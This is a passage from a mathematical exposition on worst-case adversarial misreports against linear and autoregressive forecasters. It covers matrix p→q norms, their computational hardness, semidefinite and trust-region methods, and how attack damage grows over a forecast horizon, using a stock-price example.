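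The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) shows how this goes wrong. An attack (a, b) does damage 25(a² + b²) + 40ab, the squared length of the change in the outputs. Suppose that each input can change by at most 1. The attack (1, −1) does damage 10. Lowering a from 1 to 1 − ε gives 10 − 10ε + 25ε², which is less than 10 for every ε between 0 and 0.4, and shrinking b in the same way has the same effect. A search by small improvements that reaches (1, −1) will therefore stop there, although the attack (1, 1) does damage 90. Under an energy budget, the search can stall only at a singular vector, and if that is not the best one, a small perturbation lets the search continue improving.

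When the region has flat sides, we can narrow the search to its corners. Every attack in the region is a weighted average of the corners, so by convexity it does no more damage than the worst corner, whichever norm the forecaster uses. With d inputs, a limit on the total change gives a diamond with only 2d corners, but a limit on the change to each input gives a box with 2^d.

### The nine norms

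*A top nine list* (Lewis, 2010) gives formulas and running times for all nine combinations of the 1-, 2- and ∞-norms. In the table, d is the number of inputs, h is the number of outputs, and running times are approximate counts of arithmetic operations, ignoring constant factors. A sign pattern is a vector whose entries are all 1 or −1. The last column applies each formula to the two-day stock forecast with c = 1.

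| Norm | Attacker's limit | Damage the forecaster counts | How to compute it | Cost | Two-day forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→1 | total misreport | sum of the changes in all outputs | largest 1-norm of a column | dh | 2.75 |
| 1→2 | total misreport | length of the change | largest 2-norm of a column | dh | 1.95 |
| 1→∞ | total misreport | largest change in any output | largest entry, ignoring signs | dh | 1.50 |
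| 2→1 | energy | sum of the changes | largest ‖Mᵀu‖₂ over sign patterns u, one sign per output | dh·2^h | 3.72 |
| 2→2 | energy | length of the change | largest singular value | d³ | 2.63 |
| 2→∞ | energy | largest change | largest 2-norm of a row | dh | 1.95 |
| ∞→1 | each input | sum of the changes | largest ‖Mu‖₁ over sign patterns u, one sign per input | dh·2^d | 5.25 |
| ∞→2 | each input | length of the change | largest ‖Mu‖₂ over sign patterns u, one sign per input | dh·2^d | 3.72 |
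| ∞→∞ | each input | largest change | largest 1-norm of a row | dh | 2.75 |

Six of the nine norms are cheap, and the other three have costs that double with each additional input or output.

The formulas for 1→1 and ∞→∞ are easy to swap, since one uses columns and the other uses rows. The mistake would not show in the two-day forecast, because both norms equal 2.75. They happen to match because Thursday's weight in the Friday forecast and Wednesday's weight in the Saturday forecast both have size 1.5, so the columns contain the same sizes as the rows. Applying the rule once more gives Sunday = 0.375 · Thursday − 1.25 · Wednesday, which adds the row (−1.25, 0.375) to M. The columns then have 1-norms of 3.75 and 3.125, so the 1→1 norm rises to 3.75. The rows have 1-norms of 2.5, 2.75 and 1.625, so the ∞→∞ norm stays at 2.75. A forecaster who swapped the formulas would underestimate by more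 than a quarter what an attacker with a limited total can do to the sum of the three forecasts.

Lewis reports a mistake of this kind in an earlier published list of these norms by Drakakis and Pearlmutter, which has a wrong formula for ∞→2, probably because of a typographical error.

### Two easy cases

When the attacker has a limit on the total, the worst attack changes a single input. To see this, let m₁, …, m_d be the columns of M, so that Mα = α₁m₁ + … + α_d m_d. For any norm of the change,

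‖Mα‖ ≤ |α₁|‖m₁‖ + … + |α_d|‖m_d‖ ≤ ‖α‖₁ · max ‖m_j‖.

The attacker reaches this bound by putting the whole budget on the input whose column has the largest q-norm, so the 1→q norm equals that column's q-norm for every q. In the two-day forecast, this input is Thursday for q = 1 and q = 2, and the two days tie for q = ∞.

(The printed proof in Lewis takes a different route for 1→2 and contains a false step. It equates the sum over rows of the largest squared entry with the largest column's sum of squares. For the 2×2 identity matrix these are 2 and 1. The formula itself is correct, as the inequality above shows.)

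When the forecaster counts only the largest change in any output, we can treat the outputs one at a time. Output i changes by rᵢ·α, where rᵢ is row i of M, and the attacker can make this change as large as the dual norm of rᵢ. The attacker picks the output where this norm is largest. The p→∞ norm is therefore the largest dual norm of a row, and the best attack is the one already derived for a predictor with one output. *Estimating the Matrix p → q Norm* (Guth, Maldague and Urschel, 2023) gives the same attack for general p.

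These two results are really one. The q-norm of a vector u equals the largest value of y·u over all y whose dual norm is at most 1, so

‖M‖_{p→q} = max y·Mα = ‖Mᵀ‖_{q\*→p\*},

where p\* and q\* are the dual exponents (1 and ∞ are dual to each other, and 2 to itself). Transposing M turns columns into rows, so the column rule for 1→q becomes the row rule for p→∞. It also turns 2→1 into ∞→2. An algorithm for either problem solves the other.

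### Unequal limits

The limits can differ between inputs. If an attacker can shift Wednesday's price by 1 and Thursday's by only 0.5, we halve the second column of M and use the ordinary box formula. More generally, a budget ‖Gα‖_p ≤ c with an invertible G and a loss ‖Vu‖_q lead to the p→q norm of VMG⁻¹, by the same change of variables as in the 2→2 case.

Kulmburg (2025), in *The Generalized Matrix Norm Problem*, studies budgets ‖Bα‖_p ≤ 1 in which B may have more rows than columns, as happens when the forecaster limits more quantities than there are inputs. We can then no longer undo B by a change of variables, and the simple duality rule fails.

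The easy column formula can also fail. Suppose an auditor limits the combined size of the two misreports and the distortion in the day-to-day change, so that |α_W| + |α_T| + |α_T − α_W| ≤ 1. The permitted region is a hexagon with corners at (±½, 0), (0, ±½) and ±(½, ½). The last two corners change both inputs at once, which no corner of a diamond does. For a rule that adds the two prices, the best attack on one input shifts the output by ½, but the attack (½, ½) shifts it by 1. The row rule still works in a more general form. For each output, we maximize a linear function over a convex region, which standard methods do efficiently.

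### Box budgets

An attacker with a separate limit on each input should push every input to its limit, because the worst attack lies at a corner of the box of allowed changes. The attacker then has to choose only the sign of each change. Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan describe this choice geometrically, as reversing some of the columns of M, drawn as arrows, to make their sum as long as possible. Reversing all the arrows leaves the length unchanged, so we can fix the first sign and check only 2^(d−1) patterns.

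For the two-day forecast with a squared loss, this leaves two patterns to check. Raising both prices by 1 changes the forecasts by 0.5 and −0.25, for a loss of 0.3125. Raising Wednesday's price by 1 and lowering Thursday's by 1 changes them by −2.5 and −2.75, for a loss of 13.8125. The worst attack is therefore (1, −1) or its opposite, and the ∞→2 norm is √13.8125 ≈ 3.72.

The spectral norm gives a quick upper bound on the worst-case loss over a box. No attack in a box of half-width c is longer than c√d, so the worst-case loss is at most d times the worst-case loss for an energy budget with the same c. In the example, the bound is 2 × 6.918 ≈ 13.84, barely above the true value, because the worst energy attack, about (0.677, −0.736), points almost exactly at a corner of the box. But for a rule that ignores all but one of its hundred inputs, the bound overstates the worst-case loss by a factor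 of 100.

The ∞→∞ norm is also a maximum over corners, so a naive calculation would take dh·2^d operations. Treating the outputs separately reduces this to dh. Lewis, building on earlier work by Rohn, shows that there is almost certainly no similarly efficient shortcut for the ∞→1, ∞→2 and 2→1 norms.

### How hard the other norms are

A construction in *Matrix p-Norms Are NP-Hard to Approximate If p ≠ 1, 2, ∞* (Hendrickx and Olshevsky, 2009) shows where the difficulty comes from. It uses the maximum cut problem, which is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. This problem is NP-hard. The corresponding predictor has one input for each point and one output for each link, and each output is the difference between the inputs at the link's two ends. A forecaster who reports the price gaps between pairs of markets uses a rule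 like this.

If each misreport is 1 or −1, the signs divide the points into two groups. The output for a link changes by ±2 if the link joins the two groups and by 0 otherwise. The squared loss is therefore four times the number of links between the groups, so finding the worst attack is the same as finding the maximum cut. For example, with three markets and all three gaps, at most two links can join the groups, so the worst-case loss is 8. An efficient method for computing the ∞→2 norm of every matrix would solve every maximum cut problem efficiently.

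Researchers have classified most pairs of exponents. In what follows, p always belongs to the budget and q to the loss.

- *Budget exponent larger than loss exponent.* Rohn proved in 2000 that the ∞→1 norm is NP-hard to compute. Steinberg later extended this to every pair with 1 ≤ q < p ≤ ∞.
- *Equal exponents.* Hendrickx and Olshevsky prove that for every rational p other than 1 and 2, no algorithm can compute the p→p norm to relative error ε in time polynomial in the size of the matrix and 1/ε, unless P = NP.
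- *Box budgets.* They also show that for every rational q ≥ 1, there is a fixed relative error below which the ∞→q norm is NP-hard to approximate. For ∞→2, their argument rules out efficient algorithms with a guaranteed error just under 1/132, or about 0.76%.
- *Both exponents on the same side of 2, with q ≤ p.* For finite exponents with 2 < q ≤ p or 1 < q ≤ p < 2, Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan show that it is NP-hard to approximate the norm within any constant factor.
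- *Both exponents on the same side of 2, with p < q.* Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Inapproximability of Matrix p → q Norms*, prove the corresponding result for 2 < p < q < ∞ and 1 < p < q < 2, using a randomized reduction.

Steinberg conjectured that the only norms computable in polynomial time are those with p = 1, q = ∞, or p = q = 2. The results above leave open some of the pairs with p ≤ 2 ≤ q. The best-studied of these is 2→4, which combines an energy budget with a loss that penalizes large errors heavily. Barak and colleagues showed that computing this norm very precisely is NP-hard, but Bhattiprolu and colleagues knew of no proof that a constant-factor approximation is NP-hard.

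### What one can still approximate

When p ≥ 2 ≥ q, efficient algorithms approximate the norm to within a constant factor. This range includes all three norms in the table that are hard to compute.

For ∞→2 with c = 1 and Q = MᵀWM, the loss is the sum of Q_{ij}αᵢαⱼ over all pairs of inputs, so it depends on the attack only through the products αᵢαⱼ. The method replaces each number αᵢ with a vector vᵢ of length 1 in a space with many dimensions, and each product αᵢαⱼ with the dot product vᵢ·vⱼ. Sign patterns are the special case in which all the vectors lie along one line, so the new maximum, S, is at least as large as the true worst-case loss. Unlike the original problem, the new one is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimization problem that standard software solves efficiently.

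To turn the arrows back into an attack, pass a random plane through the origin, and assign 1 to the inputs whose arrows fall on one side and −1 to the others. On average, such an attack does at least 2/π of the relaxed damage, so

(2/π)S ≤ worst-case loss ≤ S.

The forecaster gets an upper bound on the worst-case loss that is at most π/2 ≈ 1.57 times the true value. The norm is the square root of this loss, so its bound is at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 times the true norm.

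In the three-market example, the best arrangement points the arrows 120 degrees apart. Each pair then differs by a vector of squared length 3, so S = 9, while the true worst case is 8. Any plane that misses the tips of the arrows separates one arrow from the other two, so the rounding finds a worst attack every time. The program is exact for any rule with two inputs, so it gives the true worst case of 13.8125 for the two-day forecast.

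An efficient algorithm with a better approximation guarantee for ∞→2 is unlikely. Bhattiprolu and colleagues prove that for p ≥ 2 ≥ q, it is NP-hard to approximate the p→q norm within any factor smaller than 1/(γ_{p\*}γ_q), where γ_r is the r-th root of the average of |g|^r for a standard normal variable g. For ∞→2, γ₁ = √(2/π) and γ₂ = 1, so the threshold is √(π/2), the same as the guarantee. By duality, 2→1 has the same threshold and guarantee.

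The threshold for ∞→1 is π/2. The best guarantee from the standard semidefinite program is Grothendieck's constant, whose exact value is unknown but lies between about 1.67 and 1.79. Guth and colleagues quote a factor of at most π/2 for all p ≥ 2 ≥ q, which is slightly too small for the standard program in the ∞→1 case.

Outside this range, the guarantees worsen slowly as the matrix grows. For the 2→q norm with q > 2, Guth and colleagues suggest trying the top singular vector and each row of the matrix as an attack, and taking the largest damage as the estimate. For the 2→4 norm of a matrix with a million rows, the true value is at most about four times this estimate. Their more general method covers every p and q, and its estimate for a million-by-million matrix is always within a factor of about 11 of the true norm.

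### Small forecasters

NP-hardness describes how the work grows for the worst matrices as they get larger, so a computer can still solve small problems exactly. Alfeld and colleagues test forecasters that use five past days to predict the next seven. With a box budget, checking all 2⁴ = 16 sign patterns takes 560 multiplications, 35 for each pattern. A computer that checks a billion patterns per second would need about half a second for a forecaster with 30 inputs, but about 18 years for one with 60.

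A long forecast horizon makes little difference to this count, because the corners of the box depend only on the inputs. The 2→1 formula instead runs over sign patterns for the outputs. If the rule has few inputs, most of the 2²⁹ patterns (about 537 million) for a 30-day horizon are impossible and need not be checked.

The reason is easiest to see in the dual problem, a box budget with two outputs. The columns of M are then arrows in a plane, and the attack chooses a sign for each arrow to make their sum as long as possible. Let u be the direction of the longest sum. Each signed arrow must point towards u's side, since otherwise reversing it would lengthen the sum. As u turns through half a circle, each arrow switches its sign once, so there are at most d patterns to check, up to reversing all the signs. A rule with 100 inputs and two outputs has at most 100 candidates instead of 2⁹⁹.

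With h outputs, the same argument leaves at most

C(d−1, 0) + C(d−1, 1) + … + C(d−1, h−1)

candidates, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For the 2→1 norm, the inputs and outputs trade places. A forecaster with five lags and a 30-day horizon therefore has at most 27,841 patterns to check. The ∞→2 and 2→1 norms are hard to compute only when the rule has both many inputs and many outputs. An analyst who predicts the profits of hundreds of companies from the sales of hundreds of items may need the semidefinite bound, but a short autoregressive rule does not.

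### Non-negative weights

If no weight in M is negative, the worst attack under a box budget is easy to find, however large M is. Raising every input by the full budget c raises output i by c times the sum of the weights in row i, and no attack within the budget can change that output by more. The same attack therefore maximizes the change in every output, so it is the worst attack for every loss that grows with the size of the changes. The ∞→q norm of M is then the q-norm of its row sums.

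Applying the rule Friday = 0.6 · Thursday + 0.3 · Wednesday a second time gives Saturday = 0.66 · Thursday + 0.18 · Wednesday. Raising both reported prices by 1 raises the forecasts by 0.9 and 0.84, for a squared loss of about 1.52. If one price is raised by 1 and the other lowered by 1, the loss is only about 0.32. A uniform shift does more harm here because rules that average past prices are vulnerable to a false level. It does less harm in the running example, where the rule extrapolates a trend and is vulnerable to a false trend instead.

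Objois and Vladu (2025) note in *Approximating q → p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* that the same argument applies if we can make every weight non-negative by reversing the signs of some inputs and outputs. The running example has this property because its Wednesday weights are all negative and its Thursday weights are all positive, so (−1, 1) is the worst box attack under every q-norm. This remains true when we add Sunday but fails when we add Monday, whose forecast is −0.6875 · Thursday − 0.375 · Wednesday. To move Monday's forecast as far as possible, the attacker must shift both prices in the same direction, which hardly affects Friday's forecast.

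The 2→1 norm is also easy to compute when the weights are non-negative. The sum of the changes is largest when all the misreports have the same sign, and it then equals the dot product of α with the column sums, so the norm is the 2-norm of the column sums. The remaining cases are exponents strictly between 1 and 2 or between 2 and ∞. An example is a 4-norm budget, which penalizes a large misreport on one input more heavily than an energy budget does but less rigidly than a box does.

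For these exponents, the problem is tractable when p ≥ q. Let uᵢ be the share of the budget spent on input i, so that αᵢ = uᵢ^{1/p} and the shares add up to 1. Steinberg showed that the damage is a concave function of the shares, so gradually moving the budget from one input to another brings diminishing returns. Every local maximum is therefore a global maximum, and an uphill search cannot get stuck at a lower one.

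An iteration proposed by Boyd in 1974 exploits this structure. Each round replaces α by

(Mᵀ(Mα)^{q−1})^{1/(p−1)},

with the powers applied to each entry separately, and then rescales the result to fit the budget. When p = q = 2, this is the power method. Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan proved that it converges in polynomial time for non-negative matrices with p ≥ q. For the averaging rule above with p = 4 and q = 2, starting from equal misreports, the ratio of Wednesday's misreport to Thursday's settles at 0.73 within two rounds. The ratio is about 0.38 under an energy budget and 1 under a box budget.

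Objois and Vladu give a method with a much better guarantee. It starts with a guess V at the norm and a small positive misreport on every input. Each round, it scores every input by comparing the damage gained from raising that input's misreport slightly with the budget this uses. If an input's score is above a threshold set by V, the method multiplies its misreport by a fixed factor. If no score is above the threshold, the guess was too high. Otherwise the misreports keep growing, and once they are large enough, scaling them down to fit the budget gives an attack that does at least (1 − ε)V damage. Repeating this with different guesses narrows down the value of the norm.

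Apart from logarithmic factors, the running time is the number of nonzero weights divided by pε. For a 4-norm budget and an error of 1%, this is about 25 passes through the matrix. The earlier guarantee for Boyd's iteration was d(d + h)²/ε passes. With a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, that is 4 billion before dividing by ε. When p < q, nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that works for all non-negative matrices.

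### One-sided and total limits

The trader and the hacker can only raise figures, so their permitted regions are not the unit balls of any norm. But the regions have flat sides, so the worst attack is still at a corner.

For the trader, the conditions are α ≥ 0 and α₁ + … + α_d ≤ c. The corners of this region are the zero attack and the d attacks that use the whole store on one input. The worst attack therefore uses it all on the input whose column has the largest q-norm, and the damage is c times the 1→q norm. An attacker who could also lower figures would do no more damage, since a single-input attack does the same damage in either direction. In the two-day forecast with c = 1, the trader uses the whole store on Thursday, for a squared loss of 3.81. If the forecaster also counts Sunday, the trader does better to attack Wednesday, for a squared loss of 4.81 rather than 3.95 on Thursday.

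The hacker can raise each input by anything from 0 to c but cannot lower it, and this one-sided limit can make the worst-case loss much smaller. With c = 1, the corners other than zero are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with losses of 3.25, 3.81 and 0.31. The worst-case loss is 3.81, just over a quarter of the 13.81 for the two-sided box.

A forecaster with too many inputs to check every corner can get a tighter bound by measuring attacks from the centre of the hacker's region. Write α as a fixed shift of c/2 on every input plus a two-sided attack of at most c/2 on each. By the triangle inequality, the change in the prediction has length at most

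(c/2)(‖M**1**‖₂ + ‖M‖_{∞→2}),

where **1** is the vector of ones. In the example this is about 2.14, so the loss is at most 4.57. If all the weights are non-negative, on the other hand, the worst two-sided attack already raises every input, so the hacker can carry it out and the one-sided limit makes no difference.

One-sided boxes are no easier in general than two-sided ones. We can turn any two-sided problem into a one-sided one by replacing each input with two, one with the original weights and one with their negatives, and allowing each to increase by 0 to c. The difference between the two increases takes every value from −c to c, so a method for one-sided boxes would also solve the two-sided problem.

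If misreports can be negative, a limit on their total must apply to their absolute values. Suppose the trader can also withdraw gas, and the forecaster knows only that the net amount over the two days is at most c. The trader can report Wednesday as t too low and Thursday as t too high for any t, which keeps the net amount at zero. This changes the forecasts by 2.5t and 2.75t, so the worst case is unlimited.

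An attacker may face both kinds of limit, for example a store of 1.5 units and a pipeline that carries at most 1 unit per day. If misreports in either direction count against the store, the worst attack is (−0.5, 1) or its opposite, which moves each forecast by 2 for a loss of 8. The loss would be 8.58 with only the store limit and 13.81 with only the pipeline limit. If the trader can only inflate the figures, the worst attack is (0, 1), which causes a loss of 3.81 and leaves a third of the store unused. Using the remaining half unit on Wednesday would cut the loss to 1.25, because this rule responds mainly to the difference between the two days.

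## From the change in a prediction to its error

A norm limits how far an attack can move a prediction, but a forecaster usually cares more about how far the prediction is from the truth after the attack. The loss that Alfeld and colleagues use is zero when the attack doesn't change the prediction, even if the prediction was already badly wrong.

To measure the error instead, let y be the true outcome and let r = f(x) − y be the residual, the error that the forecaster would have made without an attack. After the attack, the error is

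f(x + α) − y = r + Mα.

The worst case now depends on the data as well as the weights, because r depends on the data. In the two-day forecast with clean forecasts of 4 and 2, suppose the true prices are 3.5 and 2.5. Then r = (0.5, −0.5), so the Friday forecast was too high and the Saturday forecast was too low.

### One output

With a single output, the attacker can shift the prediction by anything from −c‖w‖\* to c‖w‖\*. The worst error is therefore exactly

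|r| + c‖w‖\*,

and the attacker reaches it by pushing the forecast further in the direction in which it is already wrong. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove the squared version of this formula for every p-norm budget. Maurya and colleagues give the matching attack, which is the same vector as before with its sign set by the residual.

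For the Friday forecast alone, with an energy budget of 1, raising the forecast by 1.80 gives an error of 2.30, while lowering it by 1.80 gives an error of 1.30. If the residual had been 2, lowering the forecast by 1.80 would have made it more accurate.

The attacker therefore needs to know whether the forecast is too high or too low, which is hard when y is a future price. An attacker who picks the direction by tossing a coin causes a mean squared error of r² + c²‖w‖\*², or 3.50 in the example, compared with 5.30 for one who knows the outcome. Since (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), knowing the outcome can at most double the squared error.

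The forecaster does not know r in advance either, but may know its typical size from past forecasts. Let R be the mean squared error without attacks and let k = c‖w‖\*. Ribeiro and Schön show that the mean of the worst squared error lies between R + k² and (√R + k)². If the residuals are normally distributed around zero, it equals

R + k² + 2√(2/π) · k√R,

a formula that Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023) use in *Robust Linear Regression*. For a typical Friday error of √R = 0.5, the two bounds are 3.50 and 5.30, and the formula gives 4.94.

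### Several outputs

With more than one output, the triangle inequality gives a similar expression,

‖r + Mα‖₂ ≤ ‖r‖₂ + c‖M‖₂,

but now it is only an upper bound. In the example it is 0.71 + 2.63 ≈ 3.34. To reach it, the attacker would have to cause the longest possible change and also make that change point the same way as the residual. The longest change always lies along the direction u₁ = Ms₁/σ₁, called the leading left singular vector, so the bound is exact only if r is zero or a multiple of u₁. (If several singular values tie for the largest, r can be any combination of their left singular vectors.)

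The vector u₁ is about (0.68, 0.74), up to sign, so the worst attack moves both forecasts in the same direction. The actual residual, (0.5, −0.5), is about 88 degrees from u₁. Its length and the length of the change in the forecasts therefore combine almost like the legs of a right triangle, giving a worst error of about √(0.5 + 6.92) ≈ 2.72. If the residual were (0.5, 0.5), it would point almost exactly along u₁, and the worst error would be 3.34 to two decimal places.

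That last figure, √(‖r‖₂² + c²‖M‖₂²), is also a lower bound on the worst error, because the attacks cs₁ and −cs₁ change the predictions by equal and opposite amounts, and at least one of these changes has a nonnegative inner product with the residual. The bound from the triangle inequality is therefore at most √2 times the worst error, which may be accurate enough for a forecaster who has only a rough idea of the residual.

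The exact value requires us to maximize

‖r + Mα‖₂² = ‖r‖₂² + 2r·Mα + ‖Mα‖₂².

*Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) derives the same expression for neural networks, with the network's local linear approximation in place of M. It describes the problem as NP-hard in general. Because y is usually unknown, it assumes that y ≈ f(x), which removes the middle term and leaves the induced norm. The problem is hard with a box budget, but with an energy budget we can solve it without removing the middle term.

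### The trust-region problem

Maximizing a quadratic over a ball is called the trust-region problem. The name comes from algorithms that minimize a complicated function by approximating it with a quadratic, which is trusted only within a certain distance of the current point. Maximizing a quadratic is the same problem as minimizing its negative.

Write b = Mᵀr, so that the middle term is 2b·α. (For other loss weights and budget matrices, replace M with VMG⁻¹ and r with Vr.) An attack α of length c is the worst one if and only if some number μ ≥ σ₁² satisfies

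(μI − MᵀM)α = b.

*On local minimizers of generalized trust-region subproblem* (2021) credits this condition to work by Gay, Sorensen and Moré in the early 1980s. It is unusual, because nonconvex problems rarely come with a checkable proof that a solution is the best one, as *A numerical study of radius update rules in trust-region algorithms* (2026) points out. We can verify that the condition is sufficient by substituting it into the squared error of any other attack β:

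‖r + Mβ‖₂² = ‖r‖₂² + b·α + μ‖β‖₂² − (β − α)ᵀ(μI − MᵀM)(β − α).

The last term can only reduce the error, because μ is at least as large as every eigenvalue of MᵀM, and it is zero at β = α. The term μ‖β‖₂² is at most μc², and it reaches that value at β = α. So no attack within the budget causes a larger error than α.

It remains to find μ. If bᵢ = b·sᵢ is the component of b along the singular vector sᵢ, the condition gives α a component of bᵢ/(μ − σᵢ²) in that direction. For α to have length c, we need

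b₁²/(μ − σ₁²)² + … + b_d²/(μ − σ_d²)² = c².

Rontsis, Goulart and Nakatsukasa (2019), in *An active-set algorithm for norm constrained quadratic problems*, derive this equation, called the secular equation, and show that its largest root gives the global solution. If b₁ is not zero, the left side falls steadily from infinity to zero as μ rises from σ₁², so it equals c² exactly once in that range. A simple numerical search finds this root.

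In the example, b = (0.25, 0.125), with components b₁ ≈ 0.077 and b₂ ≈ 0.269. The equation is

0.0060/(μ − 6.918)² + 0.0722/(μ − 0.145)² = 1,

and its largest root is μ ≈ 6.995. The worst attack is about (0.705, −0.709), only two degrees from the attack that moves the forecasts furthest. The forecasts fall from 4 and 2 to about 2.23 and 0.06, which puts them 1.27 and 2.44 below the true prices. The worst error is therefore about 2.75, compared with the bound of 3.34.

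The sign of the attack now matters. Reversing the old worst attack moves the forecasts just as far but gives an error of 2.70. A local maximum lies nearby, at about (−0.647, 0.762), also with an error of about 2.70. It is worse than all the attacks around it but is not the worst overall. An attacker who searches by small improvements can get stuck there, which could not happen without a residual. Rontsis and colleagues cite a proof by Martínez that there is never more than one such non-global local maximum.

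A change of variables described in *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) removes the false peak. Along each singular vector, the attack should have the same sign as bᵢ, since reversing it would lower 2b·α without changing ‖Mα‖₂. The attacker then only has to decide how much of the squared budget, zᵢ, to spend in each direction, and maximizes the sum of

σᵢ²zᵢ + 2|bᵢ|√zᵢ

subject to zᵢ ≥ 0 and z₁ + … + z_d ≤ c². Square roots have diminishing returns, so this is a concave function and every local maximum is the global one.

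If b₁ = 0, which means the residual is perpendicular to u₁, the secular equation may have no root above σ₁². This is called the hard case. We then set μ = σ₁², compute the other components as before, and use the rest of the budget on s₁ with either sign, which gives two equally damaging attacks. Al Daas and Gould (2025), in *Extended-Krylov-subspace methods for trust-region and norm-regularization subproblems*, set the hard case aside because it has probability zero. But it includes a residual of exactly zero, for which b vanishes, the whole budget goes to s₁, and we recover the attack for a perfectly accurate forecast.

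Solving the problem exactly takes a lot of computation for very large matrices, and *Structural conditions on trust-region radius updates. Part I* (2026) lists iterative methods that find approximate solutions. Another option is to compute μ as the rightmost eigenvalue of a matrix with twice as many rows and columns. According to Rontsis and colleagues, this method is more than fifty years old, and some of its inventors later dismissed it as inefficient before others rediscovered it. A forecaster who is unsure of the budget will want to solve the problem for many values of c. Al Daas and Gould show that the solutions for different budgets lie close to a low-dimensional space. In four test problems with 10,000 variables each, 35 to 38 directions captured almost all the variation.

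The worst attack is easier to find for some other budgets and losses. If the budget limits the total misreport, the worst attack still puts the whole amount on one input, so we only need to try each input in both directions. In the example with c = 1, the worst attack raises Thursday's price and causes an error of 2.14. If the loss is the largest error in any output, we can apply the one-output formula to each row of M and take the largest result.

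### Worst-case and random errors

Most errors in data are not attacks. Suppose that α has length c but its direction is random, with all directions equally likely. By symmetry, different entries of α are uncorrelated, and since the squares of all d entries add up to c², each has a mean of c²/d. The mean squared change in the prediction is therefore

c²‖M‖_F²/d,

where ‖M‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries of M. For the two-day forecast, the formula gives the earlier average of 3.53, against a worst case of 6.92. The residual adds ‖r‖₂² to the mean squared error, since the middle term averages to zero. This gives 4.03, compared with 7.58 for the worst attack.

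The sum of the squared entries also equals σ₁² + … + σ_d², so the ratio of the worst squared change to the average one is

dσ₁²/(σ₁² + … + σ_d²).

The denominator is at least σ₁² and at most dσ₁², so the ratio lies between 1 and d, depending on how unequal the singular values are. If they are all equal, every attack of a given length does the same damage and the ratio is 1. This is true of a rule that predicts each of several stocks will keep its current price. If only one singular value is positive, as with any single-output predictor, the ratio is d. In the two-day forecast, the second singular value is so small that the ratio is 1.96, almost the maximum of 2.

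A rule with h outputs has at most h positive singular values, so the ratio is at least d/h. Rules with many inputs and few outputs therefore always have a wide gap between random and worst-case errors. With a hundred inputs and one output, fewer than one in 100,000 random attacks cause even half the largest possible shift. Balda and colleagues note a similar gap in neural networks, which can withstand random noise and still fail under a small, deliberately chosen perturbation.

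### Small norms and useless forecasts

A forecaster who ignores the data and always predicts the same number has M = 0. The norm of M is then zero for every kind of budget, and no attack can move the forecast, but it may be far from the truth every day. Dohmatob and Scetbon describe this conflict between accuracy and robustness for a single output. When the data come from a linear rule plus noise, the true rule has the smallest ordinary error, but the rule whose weights are all zero has the smallest dual norm. A forecaster who fits a model to withstand attacks has to compromise between a small error and a small norm.

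Which forecast is better depends on the budget. Suppose a constant forecast misses the two true prices by a combined length of 2. Without an attack, the two-day rule has an error of only 0.71. Its worst-case error rises with the budget c and reaches 2 when c is about 0.70. Beyond that, the constant forecast has the smaller worst-case error. Judged by the norms alone, the constant forecast would look better at every budget.

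Very accurate rules can also have large norms. In an example by Ribeiro and Schön, each of m inputs equals y/√m plus independent noise with variance 1/m, and the rule gives every input a weight of 1/√m. (The paper prints the scaling factor as 1/√m, but its results require √m.) The noise averages out, leaving a mean squared error of 1/m. But the weights have a 1-norm of √m, so an attacker who can shift each input by up to c can shift the prediction by up to c√m. With c = 0.1, increasing m from 100 to 10,000 reduces the typical error from 0.1 to 0.01 but increases the worst shift from 1 to 10.

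### Units, scaling and the size of the budget

Part of that increase comes from keeping c fixed while the inputs shrink. With 100 inputs, the typical input has a size of about 0.14, so a shift of 0.1 is smaller than the input. With 10,000 inputs, the typical size is 0.014, and the same shift is seven times as large as the input. If c shrank in proportion to the inputs, the worst shift in the prediction would stay at 1.

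Dohmatob and Scetbon therefore call an attack small only if its budget is much smaller than the average norm of the data. For a hundred independent inputs with variance 1, the typical length of x is about 10, so an attack of length 1 is modest. If each input has variance 1/100 instead, the typical length of x is about 1, the same as the attack. In the two-day forecast, x = (2, 4) has length 4.47, so a budget of 1 allows misreports of up to about 22% of that length.

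The units of the inputs matter for the same reason. If the forecaster records Wednesday's price in cents and Thursday's in dollars, the Wednesday weights become a hundred times smaller and the spectral norm of M falls from 2.63 to about 1.95, although the forecasts stay the same. The norm falls because the condition α_W² + α_T² ≤ 1 now limits the attacker to one cent on Wednesday but still allows a dollar on Thursday. Converting the budget matrix along with the data prevents this change. If the new inputs are Dx, then M becomes MD⁻¹ and G becomes GD⁻¹, so the product VMG⁻¹ stays the same. Dividing each input by its standard deviation and then using a plain energy budget is also a choice of budget matrix, and it assumes that more variable inputs are easier to falsify.

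We can therefore compare two models only if they predict the same outputs in the same units and face the same budget. Which model ranks as more robust can also depend on the type of budget. Under an energy budget, a rule with weights (1, 1) has a smaller worst shift than one with weights (1.5, 0), 1.41c against 1.5c. Under a per-input budget, the first rule has the larger worst shift, 2c against 1.5c. Likewise, in Ribeiro and Schön's simulations of models with more inputs than training examples, adding still more inputs made the models more robust to attacks with an energy budget but less robust to attacks with a per-input budget.

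## How the worst case grows in autoregressive forecasters

An autoregressive forecaster uses its own forecasts as inputs to later ones. A misreport that changes Friday's forecast therefore changes Saturday's too, and Saturday's change carries into Sunday's. Depending on the weights, the effect may die out, persist or grow.

### From lags to a matrix

A rule with d lags predicts each value from the previous d:

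x_t = θ₁x_{t−1} + θ₂x_{t−2} + … + θ_d x_{t−d}.

In 2016, Alfeld and colleagues wrote the repeated use of such a rule as a matrix power. They keep a list of the latest h values, oldest first, where h is the number of days to forecast. One step forward drops the oldest value, moves the others up one place and puts the new forecast at the end. The one-step matrix S does all this in a single multiplication. For the running example, with θ₁ = 1.5, θ₂ = −1 and h = 3, S has rows

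(0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 1.5).

The forecaster has only d observed values, so a padding matrix Z places them at the end of the list and fills the rest with zeros. Here Z has rows (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying by Z and then three times by S gives

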